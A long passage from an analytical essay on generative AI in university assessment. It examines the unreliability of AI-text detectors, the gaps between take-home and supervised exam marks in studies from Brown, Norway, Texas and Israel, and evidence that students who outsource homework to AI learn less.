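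Independent tests also found the detectors unreliable. In one cited by Ansari, Debora Weber-Wulff and colleagues tried 14 tools, and none reached 80% accuracy. False positive rates, the share of human work that a tool wrongly flags, ran as high as 50%. Weixin Liang and colleagues found that detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native English writers but classified native writers' essays almost perfectly. A university that relied on those tools would have accused honest students largely because English was not their first language.

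Both tests date from 2023, and their error rates may not apply to detectors sold in 2026. MIT's committee still called detection software "quite unreliable" in August 2026, but that was a judgement from its inquiry, not a new measurement. The case against relying on detectors shouldn't depend on the worst results from three years ago, so it should also be tested on the assumption that the sellers are right about a false positive rate of 1%.

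If each essay by an honest student has a 1% chance of being falsely flagged, and the errors are independent, a student who submits 30 essays over a degree has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.99^30) of at least one false flag. In a cohort of 1,000 such students, about 260 would have to explain honest work at some point. If the chance of a false flag were 0.1% per essay, about 30 would.

Errors probably aren't independent, because a student whose style resembles a model's in one essay will tend to write that way in the next. In the extreme case, the detector would flag every essay by the same ten students and nobody else's. The average rate would still be 1%, and far fewer students would be accused, but those ten would each be accused 30 times. A detector with a low overall error rate can therefore still be seriously unfair to second-language writers or anyone else with an unusual style.

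The reliability of a flag also depends on how many of the essays were AI-written. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If 200 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, it will flag 160 of those and eight human-written ones, so about 95% of its flags will be right. If only 20 were AI-written, it will flag 16 of them and about ten human-written ones, so nearly four flags in ten will be wrong. The marker doesn't know how many were AI-written, and so can't tell how reliable a flag is. The detector also misses 40 AI-written essays in the first case, and Dawson and colleagues have warned that assessors may place too much confidence in work a detector hasn't flagged.

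Students can also edit AI text or use software that disguises it. Light editing has defeated some detectors, according to classroom accounts that Ansari cites. Reagle (2026), a lecturer whose students write for Wikipedia, describes one who seemed to have edited AI text until it passed a detector called Pangram, but a stock phrase typical of AI writing gave it away. Careless students will still get caught this way, but others can avoid it by deleting such phrases.

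Even a perfect detector would assess only wording, while a grade usually certifies thinking. A student can take the thesis, structure and choice of evidence from a model and then write every sentence personally, and the detector would correctly classify the essay as human-written. A mathematics problem set may contain almost no wording to assess, since a correct derivation can look the same whoever found it.

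Of the 23 institutional documents in Ansari's sample that discuss detectors, 16 reject them, five treat their results only as an indication, and one, from United Arab Emirates University, requires staff to use them.

### Version histories and other traces

Word processors such as Google Docs keep a version history, which records how a document changed over time. *Cheating beyond ChatGPT*, a report on AI browsers by the radio station Mix 94.5, suggests that teachers use this history to see whether an AI assistant completed the whole work. An essay that grew over ten days, with false starts and deleted paragraphs, looks different from one that was pasted in all at once.

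A document's editing record shows when words were entered, but not where the ideas came from. A student can retype a model's essay, while an honest student may draft on paper or in another program and paste in the finished text. Students can also reconstruct outlines, notes and successive drafts afterwards. These are more useful for teaching than for proving authorship, since a tutor who reads a weak outline in the third week can help before the student bases an essay on it.

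Universities can also compare a suspicious essay with the student's earlier work. This is more informative if some of that work was supervised. Otherwise the university may be comparing one AI-written essay with another, or mistaking improvement over a term for misconduct.

### The best case for imperfect evidence

Guy Curtis's argument for enforcing limits on AI depends on combining sources like these. Courts and doctors routinely combine several individually inconclusive signs, and in principle universities can too.

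Suppose that models write a fifth of the essays in a course. A mediocre detector flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest, so a flagged essay has a 67% chance of being AI-written. Suppose also that a single large paste appears in the version history of 60% of AI-written essays and 10% of the others. If the two signs are independent within each group, an essay with both has a 92% chance of being AI-written. These rates are invented, but the same calculation applies to real ones.

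The calculation goes wrong when both signs have the same innocent cause. A student might draft in Chinese, translate the draft with software the course permits, and paste the English version into the submission. The detector may then flag the essay because of the translation, and the version history will show a single paste. Because the translation explains both signs, the calculation gives the second one far too much weight.

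Layered evidence is useful for deciding which students to talk to. In England and Wales, students can take complaints about their university to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), and the OIA's *Casework note* on AI describes a fair procedure. The burden of proof is on the university. Staff should tell the student what raised the suspicion, share any detector report and explain what they think the file's metadata shows. They should ask how the student worked and invite notes or drafts. They can also question the student about the essay, allowing for how long ago it was written. They should consider whether a disability or writing in a second language could explain what looked suspicious.

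A procedure like this can establish misconduct in some cases and may deter others, but it does little to establish who wrote the rest of the class's work. Suppose a marker thinks there is a 40% chance that a model wrote an essay. On the balance of probability, the university can't find the student guilty, so the mark stands. But a 60% chance that the student wrote the essay is a poor basis for certifying what the student can do. Misconduct procedures rightly give the student the benefit of the doubt, but the university then certifies the student's ability to employers as if there were no doubt.

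The students this evidence identifies also tend to be careless. A student who uses a model but edits thoroughly, works in stages and reads the essay before a possible interview leaves much the same traces as an honest one. Premise 3 is therefore too strong if it means that nobody can ever establish who used a model, but it holds for most scripts in a large course, where the marker has neither grounds for an accusation nor positive evidence of authorship.

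### Tasks that models find hard

Setting work that models can't do is more ambitious because it changes the task itself. The obvious way is to make questions harder. Borges and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy on bachelor's-level questions was 38 percentage points lower on those that instructors rated "very hard" than on those they rated "very easy", but only 11.5 points lower on "hard" questions than on "easy" ones. They call harder assessment "a half-solution", partly because GPT-4 struggled with the kinds of question on which students also did worst. If a teacher raises the difficulty until the model fails, most of the class may fail first.

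The protection also weakens as models improve. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) tested a series of models on assignments in Python and game theory, collecting ten answers to each question. In game theory, the models answered easy questions almost perfectly. Earlier models did worse on the medium and hard ones, but accuracy rose clearly as models became more capable. If a teacher checks an assignment against one model in the summer, students may have a better one by the winter.

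Other designs ask for personal or local material, such as data the student collected, a reflection on a mistake or an analysis of last week's class. Gonsalves argues that this kind of context makes assessment more resilient, because AI handles complexity and personal interpretation poorly. Ansari replies that the evidence for this dates from 2023 and that current tools can complete many such tasks. A student can give a model the data and the class notes. In a small experiment at two British universities, markers' accuracy in telling AI-assisted work from human work ranged from 33% to 86%, and more realistic tasks made no difference.

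*Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (2026) proposes a cleverer design that accepts students will use AI and measures what they add to it. The teacher first has AI produce solutions under a published procedure and scores them on several measures, such as speed and memory use. The best trade-offs among those solutions form a frontier, which the teacher fixes before marking. Students get credit for a program that goes beyond this frontier on a hidden test. If no student does, the teacher learns that the assignment can't separate skilled students from the AI baseline.

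This is a more honest test than a homework question written in the hope of confusing a chatbot. But it works best for programs that a computer can run and score. It also favours students who use AI well, as its designers intend, and that is a different ability from the one in premise 1. A first-year student could understand sorting algorithms thoroughly and still be unable to improve on a good model's code. The proposal also relies on design reports, records of prompts and, if the teacher chooses, oral questions to connect the program with the student's own skill.

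Changing a task's structure is therefore not enough to establish who did the work. The structural changes Barba and Stegner recommend include redesigned tasks and records of the working process, but students can complete both at home with a model's help. In Ansari's terms, redesigned tasks only add friction. Process records fall between friction and assurance, because they make the student's work visible and support an oral or supervised check, but can't establish on their own who did the reasoning. Assurance still requires the student to do some of the thinking in front of a person.

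In a small class, a tutor who has argued with a student about an essay every week for a term may know very well whose ideas are in it. A lecturer with 300 students doesn't have that knowledge. GPT-4 also answered more questions correctly in the largest EPFL courses (69.9%) than in smaller ones (about 60%).

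## Marks from take-home and supervised exams compared

A university that can't tell who wrote a take-home exam can still use the marks as evidence if the students who do well at home also do well in the exam hall, even if some had help. Before ChatGPT, there were good reasons to think they did. Marks from Brown University, Norway, Texas and Israel now suggest that take-home results are no longer a reliable guide to exam-hall results, although the best-known case is not the most informative.

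### The baseline before language models

In March 2020 the pandemic closed Iowa State University's classrooms halfway through a semester. Many courses had already held supervised exams, and the same students took the remaining exams online with nobody watching. *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning* (Chan and Ahn, 2023) compared the average marks of 1,998 students before and after the move in 18 of these courses, from art history to veterinary pathology.

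The correlation between the two sets of marks was 0.59, on a scale where 0 means that one mark does not help predict the other and 1 means that it predicts it perfectly. The correlation was positive in all 18 courses and did not vary significantly with subject, level, class size or type of question. Because a student's marks can differ even between two supervised exams, Chan and Ahn also obtained marks from nine of the courses in other semesters, when they were taught wholly in person. In those semesters, the correlation between marks from the first and second halves was 0.74. Squaring the correlations shows that earlier marks account for about 55% of the variation in later marks when both exams were supervised, and 35% when the second was not. In the nine courses with both kinds of data, the difference was smaller (0.74 when both exams were supervised and 0.63 when the second was not) and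 not statistically significant. Online exams probably provided less information about students than supervised exams, but still provided much of it.

Marks were also about 5% higher online, which a critic, P. M. Newton, took as a sign of cheating. Chan and Ahn (2023), in *Reply to Newton*, pointed to other causes. Five courses had dropped open-ended questions or moved towards multiple choice, two had allowed notes, and eight had given students a window of between 12 hours and a week. A meta-analysis of 49 earlier studies, described in *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement*, had also found a modest rise of about a fifth of a standard deviation in ability test scores when nobody supervised the test-takers.

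Chan and Ahn think averages matter less than rankings, because a teacher who finds online marks too high can raise the grade boundaries. That works if everyone gains about equally. They checked whether students who had done badly in person gained more than others online, as one would expect if the weakest cheated most, and found no sign that they had. They concede that the data would also fit a class in which nearly everyone cheated. But they think it more likely that cheating was uncommon or didn't help much, since a student who has skipped the lectures will struggle to find the right answer in a textbook or on Google.

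That last explanation no longer holds, because students can use a language model without knowing where to look. SciTechDaily's *Defying Expectations* (2023) notes that ChatGPT wasn't available when these students took their exams. Chan and Ahn also said they would worry if marks were so inflated that nearly all students performed at a similarly high level, such as 90%.

### An economics course at Brown

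In March 2026, Roberto Serrano set a take-home midterm for the first time in his proof-heavy advanced undergraduate course on welfare economics and social choice theory at Brown University. A gunman had killed two students and wounded nine on campus the previous December, and many students were anxious about sitting in a classroom. The exam was still closed-book, and Serrano made it harder than usual because students had more time. *'Humanity has chosen to become idiots'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that 40 of the 86 students scored 100 and that the average was 96, compared with between 65 and 80 in earlier years.

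Serrano and the graders then put the questions to ChatGPT. For one question that had a short, direct proof, ChatGPT gave a convoluted argument by contradiction that also appeared in dozens of scripts. The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path* (2026) adds that students who often studied together had handed in identical papers, with points lost on the same questions. Some of the inflation may therefore have come from collusion without AI.

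Serrano told the class that the final would be in person, and that only the final would count if its marks didn't roughly match the midterm's. Eighteen students dropped the course and nine more didn't take the final, according to the Inside Higher Ed report quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *AI leads to massive cheating at Brown* (2026). The 59 who took it averaged 48.6, and 19 of them failed. Three scored zero, and only two came within 10% of their midterm mark, according to Tom's Hardware's *Professor suspected AI-powered cheating on take-home midterms, makes finals in-person*. Serrano then voided the midterm and made the final worth 80% of the course grade, according to The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*.

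The 47-point drop is not conclusive because it is between two different exams, and finals often cover more material than midterms. A chart in Duke Kunshan University's *AI × LEARNING* (2026) shows that no earlier final in the course had averaged below 65. Finals there were evidently not usually much harder than midterms, though this one may have been.

The class had also changed. It normally attracted at most 30 students, and Serrano attributes the jump to 86 to the promise of take-home exams. *No! You're saying students cheat?*, a blog post, quotes El País's description of the usual intake as few students "but very good ones". If 30 of the 59 students who took the final were of the usual kind and averaged 70, the other 29 would have needed to average about 26 to bring the class average down to 48.6. An average that low is possible in a proof-based course full of people who enrolled for its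 exam format. The record low could have occurred even if the usual kind of student had learned as much as ever.

Students may not have prepared for the classroom exam, either, and some of them had dreaded it. The Next Web's *'We cannot choose to become idiots'* reports that Serrano had originally offered a take-home final as well. Anyone who planned the term around that offer had less reason to memorise definitions and practise proofs at speed.

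These explanations could account for much of the low final, but not for the 96 on the midterm, because a larger and presumably weaker class taking a harder exam should have scored below the usual range. The pattern of departures is also hard to explain innocently. Gioino reports that 22 of the 27 students who left (81%) had scored 100 on the midterm, compared with 18 of the 59 who stayed (31%). Fear of the classroom might explain why students left, but not why so many of them had perfect scores, since students who had earned those scores should have had the least to fear from a supervised final.

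Widespread unauthorised help on the midterm is by far the most likely explanation for the marks, the odd proof and the departures together. But the 47-point difference is a poor measure of how much that help raised marks, because it also includes the effects of a new exam and a lack of preparation.

Mexico's national university, UNAM, faced a similar puzzle on a larger scale when it moved its entrance exam online in 2026. According to Times Higher Education's *Mexican university suspends admissions after cheating scandal* (2026), 16.3% of candidates scored 100 points or more, compared with an average of 3.5% between 2021 and 2025. The assessment expert Eduardo Backhoff, quoted in Mexico News Daily's *Inside the massive cheating scandal shaking UNAM, Mexico's top university*, considered easier exams, smarter students and cheating as possible explanations, and found only cheating plausible.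 UNAM decided to retest thousands of applicants. If they take a comparable exam under supervision, their results will allow a cleaner comparison than Serrano's, which had to use a midterm and a final.

### Five years of one Norwegian exam

The Norwegian study, *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI*, has a more orderly design. It covers 1,066 grades from 2021 to 2025 in a compulsory undergraduate course in organisational theory and leadership at UiT The Arctic University of Norway. For the first four years, students took the exam at home and could use any source, eventually including AI. In 2025 the university moved the exam to a supervised room and banned all aids. The syllabus, learning outcomes, grading criteria and lead examiner stayed the same.

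| Year | Exam | A | B | C | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Take-home | 6.8% | 21.3% | 32.3% | 3.0% |
| 2022 | Take-home | 7.0% | 23.0% | 29.6% | 4.8% |
| 2023 | Take-home | 9.0% | 25.1% | 28.0% | 5.7% |
| 2024 | Take-home | 7.0% | 24.6% | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| 2025 | Supervised, closed-book | 7.3% | 16.8% | 19.0% | 18.4% |

In 2025, 33 of the 179 students failed, whereas about seven would have failed at the average rate of the earlier years. B and C grades became rarer, while the share of A grades hardly changed. The difference in grades between 2025 and the earlier years is far too large to be chance, and failing grades account for about 81% of the statistic the researchers used to test it.

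The researchers suggest that AI had been helping marginal students pass, while the best students didn't need it. They point out that the failure rate fell to 2.1% in 2024, when AI use had become widespread in Norway, just before it rose sharply under supervision.

The failure rates from earlier years count strongly against the explanation that language models held failures down. In 2021 and 2022, when students had little or no access to capable models, 3.9% failed. In 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT was available, 4.0% failed. The dip in 2024 is also weak evidence for the explanation, because there were four failures among 187 students that year, compared with eight among 263 in 2021.

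Something other than AI therefore kept failures low in 2021, and the most obvious candidates are the textbook and the time to use it. The 2025 students had neither of these, nor AI. The grading rules made the textbook especially important, because an answer that contained no theories or models from the syllabus failed automatically, and students had to show clearly that they were "consulting" the course literature. A student who had forgotten a theory's name and definition could look them up at home but could fail in the exam room. Two of the three sample questions from 2025 also begin with an instruction to explain a concept, while none of the 2024 samples do. These conditions would produce many more failures but keep the share of A grades steady, because weaker students forget more of the syllabus. The researchers acknowledge that closed-book conditions, time pressure and exam anxiety may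 explain part of the rise in failures.

AI could still explain the jump if students were learning less by 2024 because they relied on models, and the models made up the difference at home. The take-home failure rate would then have stayed level while unaided ability fell. That may have happened, but take-home grades can't show it. The comparison lacks a supervised, closed-book exam from the same course before 2022. If 18% had failed that exam too, AI would have nothing to do with the jump.

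The department could still separate the causes by holding a supervised exam that allows the course literature but not the internet. If the failure rate fell back to around 4%, the missing books would probably explain the rise. If it stayed near 18%, the loss of outside help and the shorter time would be more likely explanations.

The study shows that the two formats lead to different decisions about who passes, but the same mismatch may have existed in 2021, before it was a concern.

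### Half a million grades in Texas

Comparing marks in the same assessment format before and after AI arrived helps isolate its effect. *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) makes this comparison using 507,076 student enrolments in 319 courses at a large public university in Texas, from every autumn semester between 2018 and 2025.

American grades had been rising for decades, so simply comparing 2022 with 2025 would attribute increases to AI that might have happened anyway. Chirikov therefore used difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of A grades rises from 40% to 50% in a course built around essays, and from 40% to 43% in a course with no writing. Whatever raised grades across the university accounts for about three points in both courses. The remaining seven points are the estimated effect of AI on the essay course. The method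 assumes that grades in the two kinds of course would have moved in parallel without AI. Nobody can observe this directly, but Chirikov found no significant difference between their trends before ChatGPT appeared.

The real analysis uses a scale of exposure in place of two groups. Chirikov had a language model list the tasks in each course's syllabus from August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, and calculated what share of them involved writing or coding. The model fitted to the grades is

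share of A grades = course effect + year effect + β × (after 2022) × (exposure) + error

where the course effect absorbs each course's usual generosity, the year effect absorbs changes common to the whole university, and β measures the extra rise in exposed courses. The estimate of β was 0.13, or 13 percentage points. Average grades rose as well, and the spread of grades narrowed.

Exposure runs from 0 to 1, so the 13 points are the gap between a course with no writing or coding tasks and one with nothing else. Few courses are near the upper extreme. A course at the 25th percentile had an exposure of about 0.06 and one at the 75th about 0.36, which implies a difference of roughly four points. Chirikov gets the same figure from a simpler comparison of courses that had any writing or coding task with courses that had none. Four points in three years is a real change in the meaning of an A,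 but it is much smaller than 13. The result is also almost entirely about writing, since coding made up only 1.2% of tasks in the average course and the estimate for coding alone is too imprecise to be useful.

Higher grades might mean that students were learning more with AI's help, or that stronger students had moved into writing courses. Either change should raise marks in supervised exams as well as at home, whereas a model that does students' work for them can raise only the marks for unsupervised work. Chirikov therefore divided the courses by whether homework, including take-home exams and quizzes, counted for more than 30% of the grade, the median. Where it counted for less, exposure to AI raised the share of A grades by 1.7 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Where it counted for more, the increase was 16 points larger, though this estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence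 interval from about 4 to 29 points. Both figures again compare the two ends of the exposure scale. Still, the rise is concentrated in the courses where students could hand the work to a model.

Chirikov also ran a placebo test, which repeats an analysis where the supposed cause should have no effect. Models help much less with speaking in front of a class, so the share of oral presentations in a course shouldn't predict rising grades. The estimate was 6 points and not statistically significant. But its margin of error runs from about −12 to +24 points, so the test can't rule out an effect as large as the main one.

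The homework comparison is more persuasive, but it assumes that homework and exams test much the same abilities. If AI feedback taught students to write better essays, and the exams in other courses mostly tested knowledge of facts, real learning could also raise grades mainly in homework-heavy courses. Teachers who suspected AI use but couldn't prove it may also have marked more generously. Chirikov had only final course grades from one university, without separate marks for homework and exams, and no record of who used AI. Even so, this is better evidence than the Norwegian study of how AI affected unsupervised marks, because it has several years of grades from before the technology and a comparison group afterwards.

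The two studies also differ in which students were affected. In Texas the extra A grades came mostly from students who would otherwise have received an A− or B+, and the share of D and F grades didn't change detectably. In Norway the share of A grades stayed the same and failures rose. If AI were the main cause in both places, one would expect the results to be more alike, although the grading scales differ a great deal. About 44% of grades in the Texas courses were already an A in 2022, compared with 7% in Norway. The difference in who was affected is another reason to suspect that the Norwegian students did worse mainly because they didn't have their books.

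### The same students in both kinds of course

Chirikov compared courses, so a change in who took them could still distort the results. Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd reduced that problem in *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity* by comparing the same students' marks across courses at a leading Israeli university. Some courses there rely almost entirely on work done at home, and others almost entirely on exams in class. Clever or hard-working students should do well in both, so these qualities largely cancel out in the comparison. If students' marks in take-home courses rise relative to their own marks in exam courses after ChatGPT appears, a stronger intake is unlikely to be the reason.

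Hausman and colleagues found that AI raised grades, especially those of weaker students, and narrowed the spread of grades. Raising the grade boundaries, as Chan and Ahn advise when unsupervised marks are too high, corrects a rise that all students share, but it can't restore the gap between a weak student and a strong one after a model has improved the weak student's work more. Employers who use grades to choose between the two have lost information that rescaling can't recover.

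Chirikov has two objections to the design. Courses that depend wholly on take-home work probably differ from exam courses in teaching as well as grading. ChatGPT also arrived as universities were returning to in-person teaching after the pandemic, and the two kinds of course may have adapted differently to that return. Comparing students with themselves doesn't solve either problem, because both concern the courses. Chirikov's own method is less vulnerable to these problems because most of the Texas courses mix homework and exams, but it can't follow individual students. Both studies found higher grades and a narrower spread where students work unsupervised, and because the studies have different weaknesses, their agreement adds some support to these findings.

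### What a gap in marks can establish

A gap between take-home and supervised marks does not by itself prove cheating. The Norwegian take-home exam permitted AI, so the whole gap there could exist without any misconduct. At Brown, the rules forbade outside help, and there is strong evidence that many students ignored them. When Serrano took the case to Brown's academic code committee, the committee asked for a separate complaint against each suspected student, with copies of the exams. Serrano called the university's response "meek", but the committee had a point, because marks can show that most of a class had help without showing which students did. Some may have worked honestly at home for days and then gone blank in the final.

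Serrano avoided having to decide who had cheated by giving most of the weight to the supervised exam. This is roughly what Dawson and colleagues recommend when they separate assessing from punishing, but it disadvantaged any honest student whose midterm no longer counted. Announcing the supervised final at the start of term would have been fairer and given everyone a reason to prepare for it.

A gap between take-home and supervised marks also doesn't show that students have learned less than they used to. A student who scores 96 at home and 48 in the hall might have scored 48 in the hall ten years ago too, but with a lower mark at home. Detecting a loss of learning requires comparing supervised marks with earlier supervised marks. Sylvia Kuo, who also teaches economics at Brown, told The Brown Daily Herald that exam scores had fallen in the past year, although the content had stayed roughly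 the same for more than a decade. This is the right kind of comparison, but it comes from one teacher and one year. A large study of Chinese secondary schools made the same kind of comparison and found that exam scores fell as homework scores rose. An experiment is better still, because researchers can give AI to some students at random and then test everyone without it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) used this design, testing students without AI right after they had written an essay and again a week later.

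Which mark is more accurate depends on what the grade is meant to certify. Chan and Ahn treat the in-person exam as the standard, partly because society relies on such exams to control entry to selective professions. That assumption is reasonable, but their data couldn't have shown that the online marks were more accurate. The supervised mark is the better measure of unaided ability. But if the Norwegian course aims to certify that students can analyse a company with the literature in front of them, some students who can do so may fail its closed-book exam.

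The same students' supervised results in the next course that builds on this one could help to settle which marks to trust. If their old exam marks predicted those results and their take-home marks didn't, the department would know which to trust for that purpose. None of the studies of marks since ChatGPT includes such a measure. Until a department has one, it has good reason to prefer the 48 to the 96 when it certifies unaided ability. But a single exam is limited evidence too, and a second supervised paper or a short oral exam would help to show whether the 48 was fair.

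## What graded homework does to learning when a model can do it

Accurate grades don't guarantee learning. Students get much of their practice from homework, which many of them do mainly for the marks. Once a model can do the homework, they can get the marks without practising.

Suppose homework counts for 20% of a course grade. One student works for six hours, gets 70% of the answers right and earns 14 points. A classmate spends ten minutes pasting the questions into a chatbot and earns 19. The classmate may do worse on the final exam as a result, but that is months away. In *An accountability moment is what makes AI work for learning*, Dickinson and Marshall (2026) describe students as making rational choices in a system that has removed the incentives to learn.

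In *Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes*, Benedek and Sziklai (2025) describe students relying too heavily on AI in their course on operations research (the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and logistics) at Corvinus University of Budapest. The exams were open-book and allowed AI. In 2023/24, one student gave an AI agent the whole program that generated everyone's exam papers and copied the output without reading it. His submission answered other students' questions as well as his own and included a good deal of gibberish. A year later, nearly everyone on the course used AI, and Benedek and Sziklai say this kind of over-reliance had become the norm.

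Not all students give in to the incentive to have a model do their homework. Greenwood (2026), in *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI*, cites Cornell research on more than 95,000 students at 20 American public universities. In that research, 37% of students said they used generative AI at least monthly, and 9% said they had used it to cheat. Even if accurate, the 9% leaves out students who use AI to skip the practice in courses that permit AI, because they aren't cheating.

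### Thirty months in one Chinese county

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, tracked supervised exam marks as generative AI spread through nine secondary schools in central China. They had 30 months of data on 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12. The pupils sat closed-book exams in every subject each month and did weekly homework on a platform that recorded when they opened and submitted each assignment. In a June 2025 survey, they reported when they had first used generative AI. Hardly any had used it in 2022, but about 80% had by then.

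Because pupils started at different times, the researchers could use a staggered version of difference-in-differences, the method Chirikov applied to grades in Texas. For pupils who started using AI in month g, the estimated effect in a later month t is

effect = (change in starters' average score from month g − 1 to month t) − (change in never-users' average score over the same months)

where never-users are pupils who still hadn't used AI by June 2025. The researchers averaged these estimates over all the starting months. Scores are percentages of the average among pupils who weren't using AI.

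| Outcome | Length of AI use | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Homework score | 6–10 months | +18% |
| Time per homework assignment | 6–10 months | −19 minutes |
| Monthly closed-book exams | 6–10 months | −20% |
| High-school entrance exam | All users, June 2025 | −7% |
| High-school entrance exam | Two years or more | −24% |
| College entrance exam | All users, June 2025 | −7% |
| College entrance exam | Two years or more | −18% |

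Losses on the entrance exams built up more slowly because those exams cover several years of material. A pupil who started using AI in January 2025 had already learned most of it.

The monthly exam losses were largest in social sciences (27%), followed by science and mathematics (22%), English (17%) and Chinese (9%). Pupils who were in the top third before they used AI lost 24%, compared with 16% for those in the bottom third. Losses also rose with AI use, from 5% among pupils who reported up to an hour a week to 30% among those reporting five hours or more.

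Strömberg and colleagues attribute most of the damage to homework outsourcing, in which pupils have a model do the assignment. Pupils who didn't use AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. After more than five months of AI use, 81% of users finished faster than that, and these pupils got very high homework scores but very low exam scores. AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time. Their earlier marks had been close to average, so they weren't simply the cleverest pupils. But they may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn with AI, so the comparison can't show that making the other pupils spend longer on homework would restore their marks.

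Homework scores also became misleading for teachers. Among pupils who didn't use AI, those with better homework did better in exams, but among AI users with above-average homework scores, those with the best homework did worse in exams.

### How reliable the Chinese estimates are

Like Chirikov's study, this one relies on the parallel trends assumption that, without AI, the starters' scores would have changed in the same way as the never-users' scores. In the ten months before the starters began using AI, the two groups' exam scores differed by only about 0.2% and moved together. The groups were also similar in family income, gender and earlier marks.

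Even among pupils with similar histories, some event could both drive pupils to AI and lower their marks. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes suggests that parents leaving to work in another part of China could be such an event. Strömberg and colleagues reply that marks almost never fall by 20% within six months among pupils who don't use AI, and that they found only five cases. Demombynes accepts that such events can't explain the whole effect, though they may explain a small part of it.

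Teachers whose pupils were struggling may also have set easier exams, so the researchers checked the result using exams that were the same across the county. They found a similar loss of about 23%.

The starting dates are a more serious weakness. Pupils reported them in June 2025, sometimes more than two years after they had started. Teachers told them to check the registration dates in their apps, but the researchers couldn't see whether they did. If the reported dates were too late, scores would have begun to fall before them, and there was no sign of that. Dates that were too early would make the effect look slower at first but wouldn't change its eventual size.

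Neither error easily explains the results for the earliest users. Pupils who said they had started in the autumn of 2022 show losses of about 25% early in 2023. But ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, and Doubao, one of the most popular tools in the survey, came out in August 2023. For much of that time, these pupils had no widely available chatbot that could do their homework well. The same problem affects the entrance exam figures of 18% and 24%, which depend on the small group who said they had started by June 2023. The estimate for pupils who started around January 2025 is more credible, since capable Chinese models were easy to get by then. Their monthly exam scores were about 16% lower after five months.

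The 20% fall in monthly exams is still a very large effect. It equals 1.4 standard deviations, partly because averages over seven to nine subjects vary less between pupils than marks in one subject do. In mathematics alone the loss was 0.84 standard deviations. Demombynes cites a gain of 0.31 from AI tutoring in Nigeria. The losses also look large beside the time saved, which was 2.2 to 2.8 hours of homework a week, or only 5% to 6% of pupils' total study time. Strömberg and colleagues think that homework teaches more per hour than other study does, and that pupils who outsource it probably outsource other schoolwork too. Both are plausible, but the study provides much better evidence that outsourcing harms learning than it does about the size of the harm.

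### What the experiments add

In a randomised trial published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had about 1,000 Turkish high-school students practise mathematics and then take a closed-book exam in the same 90-minute session. Some could use an AI system that gave direct answers. According to Strömberg and colleagues' account of the trial, access to it improved performance in practice but lowered exam scores by 17%, and the students didn't realise they had learned less.

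Other students in the trial used a version called Tutor, with limits that teachers had helped set. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails, generative AI can harm education*, from the business school where Bastani teaches, reports that these limits reduced the harm. The model could help with the same mathematics in both versions, which suggests that the harm came from how students could use it.

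The Turkish students took their exam straight after practising, so the result doesn't show what they would remember later. A randomised trial by Barcaui tested Brazilian business undergraduates after 45 days. Students who had studied with unrestricted access to ChatGPT scored about 11 percentage points (0.68 standard deviations) lower than those without it, according to maroffo (2026) in *The word permanent isn't in the paper*. If scores followed a bell curve, the average student in the ChatGPT group did worse than about three quarters of the other group. maroffo was correcting a social media claim that the loss is permanent, which a single test after 45 days can't establish. The students were learning about AI itself, so the result may not hold for other subjects.

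Benedek and Sziklai tried to run an experiment with real grades at stake. In spring 2025 they allowed a randomly chosen half of their students to use AI in class and in exams, and had the other half take their tests in an offline computer lab. The group with the lower average would receive extra points to close the gap. The main measure of learning was a short true-or-false test that everyone would take on paper without AI. It was worth only 10 of the 100 points, so that students who relied on AI would have little reason to prepare for it.

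The students complained about the experiment to the media and eventually to Hungary's state secretary for higher education, although the university's ethics board and student council had both approved it. Their protest shows how much they had come to depend on AI. Benedek and Sziklai had to merge the two groups before the final exam, which ruined the planned comparison. They still conclude that uncontrolled AI use produces disengaged students who understand little, but without separate groups the remaining data are weak evidence that AI was the cause.

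### When AI helps students learn

Some trials have found clear benefits. Greg Kestin and colleagues built an AI tutor on established teaching principles for a first-year physics course at Harvard. Students learned more from it, in less time, than they did from active learning in class. The gain in Nigeria also came from a tutoring programme. Before language models, teaching software often raised achievement in India and rural China, especially when schools supervised its use closely.

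Reviews that pool many experiments are harder to trust. Benedek and Sziklai cite one that combined 51 studies and found a large positive effect of ChatGPT on learning. But Benedek and Sziklai suspect that researchers can learn little about students who need a grade from experiments that pay students or offer them nothing. They also warn that a student's improved performance may come from undetected AI use, which researchers can mistake for learning.

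These benefits are compatible with the Chinese losses because the Harvard students used a tool designed to make them think, while the Chinese pupils chose their own. Strömberg and colleagues point out that tutoring tools are already available in China at little or no cost, yet most pupils preferred general-purpose models that gave quick answers. A school that provides a good tutoring tool still has to give pupils a reason to use it when another app will finish the work in a few minutes.

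Schools could try persuasion. Whittaker (2026), in *Pupils using AI to do coursework are cheating themselves*, wants pupils to be told that using AI may get them a grade now but leave a gap in their knowledge later. Strömberg and colleagues also think that good information about the harms might help. However, the pupils' marks fell gradually over about six months, which makes it hard for them to connect the fall with AI, and the Turkish students hadn't noticed any loss. Students also tend to take the effort of learning as a sign that they are learning badly. A warning will work better if students soon find out for themselves what they can't do.

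### Taking the marks off homework

The simplest way to remove the incentive to outsource homework to a model is to stop grading it for correctness. Richard Borcherds, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, and 1998 Fields medallist, now gives students credit for handing in homework on time, whether or not the answers are right. He says that marking for correctness gives students "a huge incentive" to use AI and penalises those who are honest. According to Tom's Hardware's *Fields Medal-winning UC Berkeley professor ends graded homework due to AI cheating*, he now grades mainly through in-person exams without electronic devices, after noticing that average scores rise a lot when exams are online.

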